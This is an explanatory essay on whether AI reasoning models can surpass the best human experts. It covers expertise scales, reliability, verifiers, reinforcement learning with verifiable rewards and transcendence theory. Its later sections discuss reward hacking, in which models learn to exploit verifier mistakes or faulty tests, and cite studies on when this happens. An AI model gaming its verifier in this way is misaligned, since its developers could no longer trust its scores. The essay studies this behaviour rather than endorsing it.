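# Can AI systems be deliberately built to reason better than the best human experts?

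## What it means to exceed the best experts, and how reasoning models are built

A large language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. A reasoning model is a language model that has been trained further, so that it works through a problem in writing, often at great length, before answering. OpenAI released an early one, o1, in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it built a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. Developers now want such systems to do work that few people do well, such as research mathematics or difficult diagnosis. Whether they can build one that reasons better than the best people in a field depends on the evidence and on what "reason", "best" and "better" mean, and public claims often fail to distinguish between several meanings of these words.

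### What counts as reasoning

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes reasoning as reaching valid conclusions through logic or inference, and divides it into kinds that match familiar expert work. Deduction draws conclusions that are certain if the premises are true, as in a mathematical proof. Induction goes from observed cases to a general rule, which is how most prediction works. Abduction looks for the likeliest explanation of a set of observations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient. Analogy applies a conclusion from one case to a similar one, and lawyers rely on it heavily when they argue from precedent. A long argument in law or philosophy usually mixes all four.

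The same paper says that automatic pattern matching would not normally count as reasoning, yet its framework judges a system by what it accomplishes, not how. These positions are hard to reconcile because an outsider often cannot tell whether a correct diagnosis came from inference or recall. Tests can only measure results, so a workable definition is that a system reasons to the extent that it reaches conclusions supported by the premises or evidence, on problems whose answers it has not already seen. The last condition is important because a model may have seen a published test question and its solution during training.

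### Which experts, and at what

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a scheme that grades AI systems against skilled adults. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. In a field of 10,000 practitioners, about a thousand people would still outperform an "expert" system, and about a hundred would outperform a "virtuoso".

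Even in board games, grading a system takes judgement. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scheme and lists AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, at the virtuoso level. But in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues call the same program superhuman in its one domain.

The choice of comparison group can change the answer. For measuring general intelligence, Burnell and colleagues recommend a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. That suits their purpose, but it can't show whether a system exceeds the best experts, because a system could beat 99% of such a sample at mathematics and remain well below a working mathematician. They also point out that a sample's maximum is a poor basis for comparison because its uncertainty is hard to quantify. The same problem makes it difficult to show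 that a machine beats the best expert, and recruiting thirty specialists does not solve it, since the best person may not be among them.

The tools available to human experts also affect the comparison. Burnell and colleagues want human participants to have the same tools as the machine. But better tools make people better experts, so the human standard keeps rising. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. They therefore limit the human side to technology available in 2010. A milder rule is enough for most comparisons. The best expert at a task is the individual who would do best at it with ordinary professional tools and reasonable time, but without the AI system under comparison. An expert who works with that system is a separate and usually higher standard.

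The standard for exceeding experts also depends on whether the system must outperform one person or a team. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Barnett proposed an exact test for surpassing individuals. Given an arbitrary mathematical statement, the system must find a correct proof or disproof within 30 days more often than any single mathematician could. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard for artificial superintelligence, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so perhaps ten times faster. A system could easily pass Barnett's test and still fall far short of this standard. Developers can also run thousands of copies of one model at once, so the AI may itself be a team. Comparing those copies with one professor is uneven, though that may not matter to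 someone who only wants the problem solved.

Because Barnett's test includes the word "arbitrary", passing it would show ability across a whole field, whereas proving one famous theorem would show ability at only one task. Neither would show ability in medicine or law. The "Levels of AGI" scheme divides breadth into only two categories, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this because breadth comes in degrees. They propose five levels of generality, with the highest covering every human cognitive task.

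### Once, or reliably

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow their account of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. They divide it into four parts, all separate from accuracy: consistency (the same result on repeated runs), robustness (little loss when the wording or conditions change), predictability (confidence that matches the success rate) and safety (limited harm when something goes wrong). Their measure of consistent outcomes for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, so a model that succeeds half the time scores 0 and a model that always fails scores 1, the maximum. Reliably beating experts therefore has to include accuracy as well. A system reliably exceeds the best expert in a field if its success rate is higher across the field's typical problems and stays higher on repeated and reworded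 attempts, and if users can foresee and contain its failures.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, one involving web browsing and file handling and the other simulated customer service. They ran each model five times on each task, and also reworded the instructions and made tools fail at random. Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, while accuracy rose much faster. The models' stated confidence came to match their success rates better, but a model that completed a task once could still fail it on the next run. The result does not transfer directly to expert reasoning, because the tasks were routine office work and each set was run with only one software set-up, but it does show that accuracy can improve without a similar gain in reliability.

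How much this matters depends on the work. A system that succeeds nine times in ten has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, which is alarming in a hospital. But a mathematician with a hard conjecture needs only one correct proof, so a hundred failed attempts do little harm if somebody can recognize the correct one.

### Verifiers

A verifier is anything that judges whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests, another model or a person. In the simplest case, it is a fixed rule that takes a question and an answer and returns 1 or 0. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines this case formally.

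Formal proof provides the strictest verifier. A person or a model can write a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean, and a program then checks whether every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The checker rejects proofs with gaps that a human referee might overlook. But it cannot check whether the formal statement matches the theorem people had in mind, so somebody still has to read the statement.

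Most expert work can't be checked as quickly or conclusively. A diagnosis may not be confirmed until an autopsy, and experts may never agree on how good a legal argument was. Developers nonetheless use the same three methods in every field: design, training and selection.

### Design

Design covers what developers build around a model without changing the model itself. Tools are the clearest example. When DeepSeek tested its model on formal mathematics in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it gave the model the Lean compiler and a search engine for proof steps, and allowed up to 500 tool calls per attempt. The model could write part of a proof, read the compiler's error messages and try again.

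Models can also reason better by thinking for longer. DeepSeek-V4 has three settings, from a quick reply to a maximum mode that adds an instruction to break the problem down and test the logic against difficult cases. However, Barnett notes that earlier models such as GPT-4 gained little from longer chains of thought when users just asked for them, and that the gains became large only once developers trained models to use them.

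With search, a system tries many approaches and drops the poor ones. In DeepSeek's more compute-intensive procedure for formal mathematics, a model writes solutions in ordinary language, then checks and filters them. The remaining solutions guide an agent (a model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal) as it writes the Lean proof. Teams of agents divide such work among copies of a model, with some proposing ideas and others criticising them. Genewein and colleagues mention systems that use tournaments to compare hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs.

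All this makes it hard to say exactly what has outperformed the expert. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people use. But they concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent.

### Training

Training starts with text prediction, which yields a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then turn to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems and earns a reward whenever an automatic verifier accepts its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure in unusual detail. For the version called R1-Zero, each training step went roughly as follows:

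- The model received 32 questions in areas such as mathematics and programming, and wrote 16 separate attempts at each.
- A rule compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the code against tests, and gave a reward for a correct result. A further reward went to attempts in the required format. Nobody graded the reasoning in between.
- The algorithm compared each attempt with the others on the same question. It subtracted the group's average reward and divided by the group's standard deviation, which gives A = (r − mean) / std.
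- It then adjusted the model to make attempts with positive A more probable and those with negative A less so, with limits on how far the model could move at once.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and that all use the right format. Counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question, so developers need problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

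DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps. Accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the most common of several answers was used. The model scored far above the average human contestant, but that is a low standard compared with those set out above. Researchers still dispute whether such training gives a model new reasoning or only makes it more likely to give right answers it could already produce, which they call sharpening.

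Where no rule can check the answer, developers train on graded judgements. They may ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model to imitate those preferences, or they may have a language model score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek did not use reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a route the designers did not intend. For the same reason, it used preference rewards for the finished R1 only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of a later stage. By 2026 the company relied much more on learned judgements. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the same network produces answers and judges them against rubrics, and the company reports robust scoring from few human annotations.

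Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that rewards based on a model's confidence, or on agreement among its answers, can reinforce mistakes that all the answers share, and a network that grades its own work seems to have the same weakness. They add that once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, human judges may need a model's help to find errors. This is the central difficulty in using graded judgements to surpass the best experts, because the people whose verdicts define success are the ones the system is meant to outperform.

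Developers often finish with distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek-V4 combines more than ten specialist models this way. The combined model generates its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each word closer to those of the specialist in the relevant subject.

### Selection

Best-of-n selection means producing n attempts and keeping the one a verifier rates highest. To measure how often there is a correct attempt to select, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Yue and colleagues use pass@k to find the limits of what a model can do. They distinguish this from practical usefulness, because a problem counts as solved even if nobody could have identified the correct attempt.

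Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 50 tries on average. If the tries are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is 0.98 to the power k, so the chance of at least one success is 18% with 10 tries, 64% with 50 and about 92% with 128. If Lean verifies all 128 attempts, the user has that same 92% chance of getting a correct answer. Without a verifier, a user who picks one of the attempts at random has a 2% chance. A majority vote may do even worse, because the right answer turns up only two or three times and a common mistake may turn up thirty times.

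Most real verifiers fall between those cases. If a verifier accepts every right answer and one in twenty wrong answers, about six wrong attempts will pass along with the two or three right ones, so an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

Lucky guesses also make a model's ability harder to judge, because faulty reasoning can produce the right number. Yue and colleagues read a base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school arithmetic problems it had solved, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. Guessing explains little of the model's success on those problems, though it could explain more when a problem has only a few possible answers.

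Developers also select what a model learns from. DeepSeek had a partly trained model generate candidate answers for R1's training, then kept the best and combined them with other material to make about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a regularly updated survey. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it removed text written by less capable models from the data for text prediction, because it judged that such text mostly rephrases what the data already contain and may do harm over long training runs.

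Finally, developers release whichever trained version does best on their tests. But if ten equally able versions are scored on the same noisy test, the highest score will overstate that version's ability, and developers can measure by how much only with a fresh test.

### The strongest systems in December 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproved since 1859. The communities around Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Also in November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2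 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields of high-value expert work but still judged it bad at software engineering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks but sees no appreciable advantage over Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday tasks.

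## Theoretical arguments that it can be done

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, but researchers have offered three main arguments that the best of those people don't set a limit on how well a model can reason. The argument from physical possibility is that better reasoners than humans could exist. The argument from transcendence concerns how a model can outperform everyone it imitates, and the argument from easy checking concerns how a model can improve without imitating anyone.

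### Physical possibility

In *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, starts from the human brain, whose existence proves that a physical system can reason at a human level. No single person is the best at every task, so AI Impacts points to the whole human population, whose members together can do any task as well as the most proficient human.

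The argument then assumes that brains are not near the limit of what is possible. Some tasks leave little or no room for improvement, since nobody can improve on perfect play at tic-tac-toe, and even a far better mind could hardly choose a much better lunch from a menu. Harder tasks seem to leave plenty of room. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of chess, in which the best program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen's in 2014, was 2882. If both ratings were on the same scale, the program would have an expected score of about 98.8% against Carlsen. The ratings come from separate pools of players, so the exact figure means little, but nobody doubts that the program would win.

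Machines are also free of some constraints that shaped the brain, which had to use little energy and fit in a head small enough for birth. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, whereas an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, and light carries signals about a million times faster than nerves do. These speeds alone overstate the machine's advantage, because a brain has billions of neurons working in parallel. But a computer can fill a warehouse, and its owners can copy or edit its program. Genewein and colleagues add that copies of a model can pool what they learn, even by averaging the changes training makes to each one. Human experts have to pass on their knowledge through speech, writing and demonstration, which is much slower.

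Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation, estimates how much more efficiently AI could learn. It estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 computing operations, and it assumed that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would need 10^29. If each operation were equally useful, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person. Forethought then estimates that AI could learn 10^4 to 10^10 times more efficiently than the brain, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution, a blind search, probably missed better learning algorithms. Only this second estimate measures the room for improvement above the human level, and it is little more than a guess. The lifetime figure also leaves out the evolution that prepared the brain for learning. Even so,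 the second estimate would have to be too high by a factor of at least 10,000 for the brain to be close to the limit.

The argument also has a mathematical version. Genewein and colleagues describe an ideal agent called AIXI, which considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans for the highest expected reward. No agent does better on average across all computable tasks when simpler tasks count for more. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but programs can approximate it more closely as they get more computing power. Ability on this measure is therefore a continuum, and the level of the best human experts is not a special point on it. But the known general approximations need far too much computing power to be practical.

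Physics and logic limit what any system can do. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light, Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and the need to run experiments on living organisms in real time. These limits apply to people too, so they are no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level.

This argument does not establish whether anyone can build such a system by known methods. AI Impacts gives the example of the exact arrangement of water in Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes, which is physically possible, since it just occurred, but which people may never be able to reproduce. AI Impacts answers that such feats are impractical when nobody can turn the goal into a workable description or when the work requires impossible precision, and that neither problem seems to apply to AI. This answer is convincing about precision, because computers copy programs exactly, but weaker about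 description, because nobody knows how to write the program for an expert mathematician's reasoning. Training instead searches for a program that scores well, which works only if the search finds one. Genewein and colleagues accept that the theoretical case for reaching superintelligence with current methods is neither complete nor conclusive.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* finds no principled reason why AI progress would stop at the level of the best humans, though it calls this evidence "somewhat anecdotal". One candidate for such a reason is that models learn from human text, which could limit them to the level of the people who wrote it.

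### Outperforming the people a model imitates

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, examined that possibility mathematically. They define transcendence as a model scoring higher than the best of the experts who produced its training data. In their set-up, k experts answer questions from the same pool, and each question goes to an expert chosen at random. An ideal learner with unlimited data then gives every answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it:

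f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and fᵢ is the behaviour of expert i. Sampling from this average is the same as picking an expert at random and copying their answer. In this setting, a model that only imitates therefore has an expected score equal to the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score.

The result changes if the model favours its most probable answers. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, written τ. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to one. If a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, the 60% rises to 69% at τ = 0.5 and to 98% at τ = 0.1. When τ is close to zero, the model nearly always gives the answer with the most support among the experts, so low-temperature sampling acts like a majority vote.

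Suppose that five experts each answer 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.683

If five experts are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 68% of the time. With 101 such experts, it is right about 98% of the time. But if all five learned the same mistaken rule and always err together, the vote is right only 60% of the time. If they err together on half the questions and independently on the rest, it is right about 64% of the time. Voting can also reduce accuracy, since five independent experts who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only 32% of the time. This is a serious problem on a field's hardest questions, where most experts may hold the same wrong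 view.

According to the central theorem, there is a temperature at and below which the model always outperforms the best expert if and only if a model that always chose the most probable answer would outperform that expert. Zhang and colleagues prove that two cases meet this condition. In the first, several specialists each know their own area and guess at random outside it, and the test covers at least two areas. In the second, a single expert knows the right answers but sometimes responds at random. The model can outperform this expert because the random errors are spread across different answers, so the correct answer to each question is the most common one in the data.

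These proofs assume that the learner has unlimited data and can fit any pattern, that every kind of question appears in training, and that each expert is equally likely to answer any question. Real text meets none of these conditions fully. Zhang and colleagues add that their framework assumes test situations match those in training, and that extending it to reasoning will require dropping that assumption.

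The researchers tested the theory on chess, using a database of about a billion human games from the website Lichess. They trained separate models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model learned only to predict the text of a game, without seeing the board or receiving the rules. To measure each model's strength, they had it play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it could not produce a legal move in five tries.

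At a temperature of 0.001, the models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random blunders, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. In their data, players' moves in common positions varied less in the sets with higher rating caps, which is consistent with this explanation.

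The improvement also varied by position, as the theory predicts. For the model with the 1000 cap, a low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. A single blunder can decide a game between weak players, so avoiding a few can make a large difference.

The experiment shows that a model can outperform all the people it imitates. However, the effect had already disappeared at a rating of 1500, which Lichess gives to new players. The experiment is weak evidence that a model could outperform the world's best players in the same way, because their errors are probably less random. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

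### Combining what different experts know

A model may also exceed each expert by combining knowledge that no single person has. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can transcend the experts it learns from. In skill denoising, the errors of individual experts cancel out. In skill selection, the model learns each subject from the people who know it, such as law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers. In skill generalization, the model combines knowledge from several experts to answer a question none of them could answer alone.

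To test all three, Abreu and colleagues took the structure of the database Wikidata and replaced its entities with fictional ones, so that no model could know the facts beforehand. They then simulated experts who each knew some of these facts, and trained language models on the sentences the experts produced.

In the test of skill denoising, each simulated expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy was close to an individual expert's. Twenty correct experts could outvote eighty mistaken ones because the mistaken ones gave many different wrong answers. People who are wrong about a real subject often give the same wrong answer, so the result shows what is possible under favourable conditions.

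Skill selection can work even when non-experts share a misconception, provided that experts write more about what they know. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that transcendence requires

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is an expert's expected score on a question, g is the probability that a text on that question comes from that expert, and E is the average over the test questions. In other words, the better expert on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it. In the experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, spread unevenly over 5,000 topics. The model still reached nearly perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own topics. The condition is plausible for specialist journals and textbooks but less so for subjects on which many uninformed people write.

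The test of skill generalization used two-step questions. For example, one expert might know who invented a device and another might know where that inventor was born, but neither alone could say where the device's inventor was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts, each within one expert's knowledge. The model correctly answered 34% of the two-step questions that required knowledge from two experts, compared with 20% for a baseline that relied on simple associations between words. When the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering, its accuracy rose above 60%.

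Writing out the step made the task easier because each part was then a fact that some expert knew, so the model needed only selection, not generalization. This helps explain why reasoning models, which write out many steps, can answer questions that no single author of their training data could. But the billion-parameter model failed on many of the combinations despite knowing nearly all the single facts, so knowledge does not combine automatically. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover "skill discovery", which presumably means acquiring an ability that none of the experts had.

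*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that imitating people would not keep AI at a human level, because models learn from almost all written sources rather than from one person. Developers can also go beyond imitation by building systems that use tools, search faster than people can, and run as many copies that exchange information quickly. These additions help most when the system can recognize a good result among the many it produces.

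### Checking is often easier than finding

In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly confirm that a finished grid obeys the rules. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but confirming that 83 × 97 does takes only a moment. RSA encryption relies on this difference, using numbers hundreds of digits long. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that an unreliable AI system can be acceptable if checking its solutions is far easier than producing them. He gives the example of differential equations, where a guessed solution is as good as a derived one once someone has substituted it into the equation and found that it works.

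Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trace the asymmetry between finding and checking solutions in computation to the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most theorists think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. For the hardest of these problems, checking a solution is far faster than any known general method of finding one.

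RLVR exploits this difference, and developers can run it in a loop. Each round of training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely, and the improved model then tries problems it failed before, or harder ones.

Suppose a model solves an easier problem in 5% of its attempts and a harder one in 0.01%. With 100 attempts at each, it has a 99% chance of solving the easier problem at least once, but only a 1% chance of solving the harder one. If training on the accepted solutions raises its success rate on the harder problem to 1%, it has a 63% chance of solving that problem at least once in another 100 attempts. The model can then learn from that solution and try even harder problems.

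The verifier in this loop compares an attempt with the rules of the problem, not with what an expert would have written, so it accepts any correct proof, including one that no human could have found. Training by imitation, by contrast, penalizes a model for departing from human text even when the model is right and the text is wrong. People still set the rules and supply the text from which the base model learns. Some versions also need known answers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by comparing its final answers with known ones, so somebody or something had already solved those problems. A proof checker does not need a known answer, and neither did AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from its rules without studying human games.

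The loop keeps working only if the model can solve at least a few problems at the start and what it learns from them carries over to harder ones. In the example above, the loop would stall if training on the easier problem improved the model only at that problem. More computing power does not guarantee success. Genewein and colleagues note that blind search fails in nearly every realistic domain, and progress usually comes from better ways of choosing what to try. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, on the practical requirements. It must be possible to restart the task, make many attempts efficiently, and reward each attempt automatically.

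The choice of verifier matters most. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that a good verifier must be accurate, require little compute and resist a model that learns to exploit it, and that such verifiers exist only for formal proofs, running programs and the rules of games. Even programs can be harder to check than to write. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will. A verifier can avoid this problem by accepting only programs that come with a proof that they stop, so the model has to make its work easy to check.

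Outside these fields, a model may be able to judge answers better than it can produce them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) says a model has a positive generation-verification gap when a verifier's choice among several of its answers is right more often than a single answer. A majority vote among a model's own answers produced such a gap on three test datasets, so the vote could serve as a training signal, though it risks reinforcing mistakes the answers share. *RLSR* (2025) proposes widening the gap by giving the judge tools the generating model lacks, such as the ability to run code. It also suggests that the judge could check more sophisticated work as the generating model improves, so the problems would get harder without people arranging them.

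There is some evidence that models learn to judge answers before they learn to produce them. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could usually confirm a fact before they could recall it. But when the researchers trained them on a changed version of a fact, the models often accepted both the old answer and the new one, so a model that learns to judge first may still judge badly. Recalling facts is also much simpler than expert reasoning.

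*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies the idea to creative writing. It reports that models could select better pieces from several of their own attempts than they produced in a single attempt, and that this advantage grew with the number of attempts and was greater for the larger of two models. However, "better" here depends on a measure of literary quality, which again relies on human taste.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) gives a reason why a learned judge might still be useful. The rule for recognizing a good answer is often simpler than the procedure for producing one, so a model may be able to learn the rule from fewer examples. It could then use reinforcement learning to find answers that satisfy the rule, including some that the people who supplied the examples never gave. This would let the model outperform those people, as long as it had learned what makes an answer good and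 not just what they tended to approve.

Time can also be an obstacle. A clinical trial can test a new drug reliably, but it takes years, and training a model may require millions of results. Unless a simulation can predict those results accurately enough, developers cannot train a model on drug discovery the way they train one on formal proof.

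## Theoretical arguments that it cannot be done reliably

The argument from easy checking depends on the verifier being right. Unit tests, human graders and language models all accept some wrong answers, and when right answers are rare, even a few such mistakes can outnumber them. Other objections come from mathematical logic, the way errors build up over long chains of reasoning, and the idea that all intelligence is specialized.

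### When a verifier accepts wrong answers

Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly in 1% of its attempts, and a verifier accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The verifier accepts the 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones, so only about 34% of the accepted answers are right. In general, the share is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

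where p is the model's success rate and f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. A million attempts would produce 10,000 accepted right answers and 19,800 accepted wrong ones, which is the same 34%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect in programming. They had models write many programs for each task, kept those that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and then checked these against a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts.

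More attempts can even make results worse across a set of problems, because the problems that need many attempts tend to be the hardest, and accepted answers to those are the most likely to be wrong. In the example above, if the model's success rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, only 5% of accepted answers would be right. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted points for accepted programs that were wrong, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing cost nothing.

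The models in that study are old, and the ceiling rises as models improve. With the same verifier, if a model were right half the time, 98% of its accepted answers would be correct. A weak verifier can also save experts a lot of work. In the 1% example, a mathematician who can recognize a correct proof would read about three accepted answers on average to find one, instead of a hundred unfiltered ones. But this helps only where an expert can tell right answers from wrong ones, and developers who want to surpass experts can't always rely on that.

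### Optimizing against the verifier

The example also assumes that the model does not exploit the verifier's mistakes. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that a system trained or selected for acceptance may learn to exploit them, because a wrong answer that the verifier accepts is rewarded as much as a right one. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target.

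Even without any training, selecting from more candidates can lead to a worse answer. The answer a verifier scores highest may be very good or merely overrated, and a larger pool contains more extreme cases of both. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* tested this with programs four instructions long. One verifier ran each program and counted how many of eight test cases it got right. The other was a simple statistical model that scored programs by the instructions they contained. With a single candidate, the average true score was 0.079. When the first verifier chose from 2,048 candidates, the true score rose to 0.831. With the second, the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 by 2,048, while the verifier's scores kept rising. In a larger version of the experiment, with about ten billion possible programs, the true score levelled off instead of falling.

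A flawed score doesn't always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a verifier that overrates every answer by the same amount. Its scores are all wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. That choice becomes risky when the errors favour particular kinds of answer.

The same distinction matters in training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the group-based reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, with a verifier that makes random mistakes. They found that the direction of learning depends on one number:

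J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

If J is above zero, the model's wrong answers gradually disappear, and the verifier's errors only slow this down. If J is zero, the model learns nothing on average, and if J is negative, the model gets worse. The verifier in the example has a J of 0.98, so it could train a model to near-perfect accuracy even though two-thirds of the answers it accepts at the start are wrong. This is possible because it rewards every right answer but only one in fifty wrong ones.

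Experiments with random errors support this analysis. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs and found that accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best average test score was 0.892 when the verifier rejected 5% of right answers and accepted 5% of wrong ones. The score was 0.869 with both rates at 30% and 0.781 with both at 50%, where the verdict is no better than chance. Nearly all these figures come from single training runs, so small differences between them mean little.

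However, real verifiers often make the same mistake every time. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error systematic when it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword, which a model can learn to produce. Suppose the 2% of wrong answers in the example are always the same ones. They then receive the same reward as right answers, and they start out almost twice as common. Rad and colleagues found that when several kinds of answer earn full reward, the one that is most common at the start eventually displaces the others. Training could therefore settle on a wrong answer.

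*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports similar results from controlled experiments. In one, the verifier accepted any number in a certain range near the right answer, and by the end of training it accepted nearly all of the model's wrong answers. The results were worse when the range lay entirely above or entirely below the right answer, which seems to have pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate. A verifier's average error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to the harm it will do.

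The best evidence that such errors can be tolerable comes from Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, who used flaws already present in a common set of programming tests. One group of models trained on the original tests, about three per task, and another on about a hundred different tests per task. After 400 steps, the second group scored only 0.2 percentage points higher on new problems, even though the original tests had rewarded some programs that failed the larger set, and about half of those rewards went to code with real bugs. The share of such rewards did not grow during training, and untrained models already wrote the same faulty programs, so the models do not seem to have learned to exploit the tests. But the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. Researchers have observed larger models learning to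 exploit their tests.

### Independent verifiers and formal proof

More verifiers can help greatly if their mistakes are independent. In the example, the odds that an answer is right start at 1 to 99. The verifier is 50 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so its approval raises the odds to 50 to 99. As *Odds Law* explains, approval from each further independent verifier multiplies the odds again. A second verifier with the same error rates raises them to 2,500 to 99, a probability of about 96%, and a third raises the probability above 99.9%.

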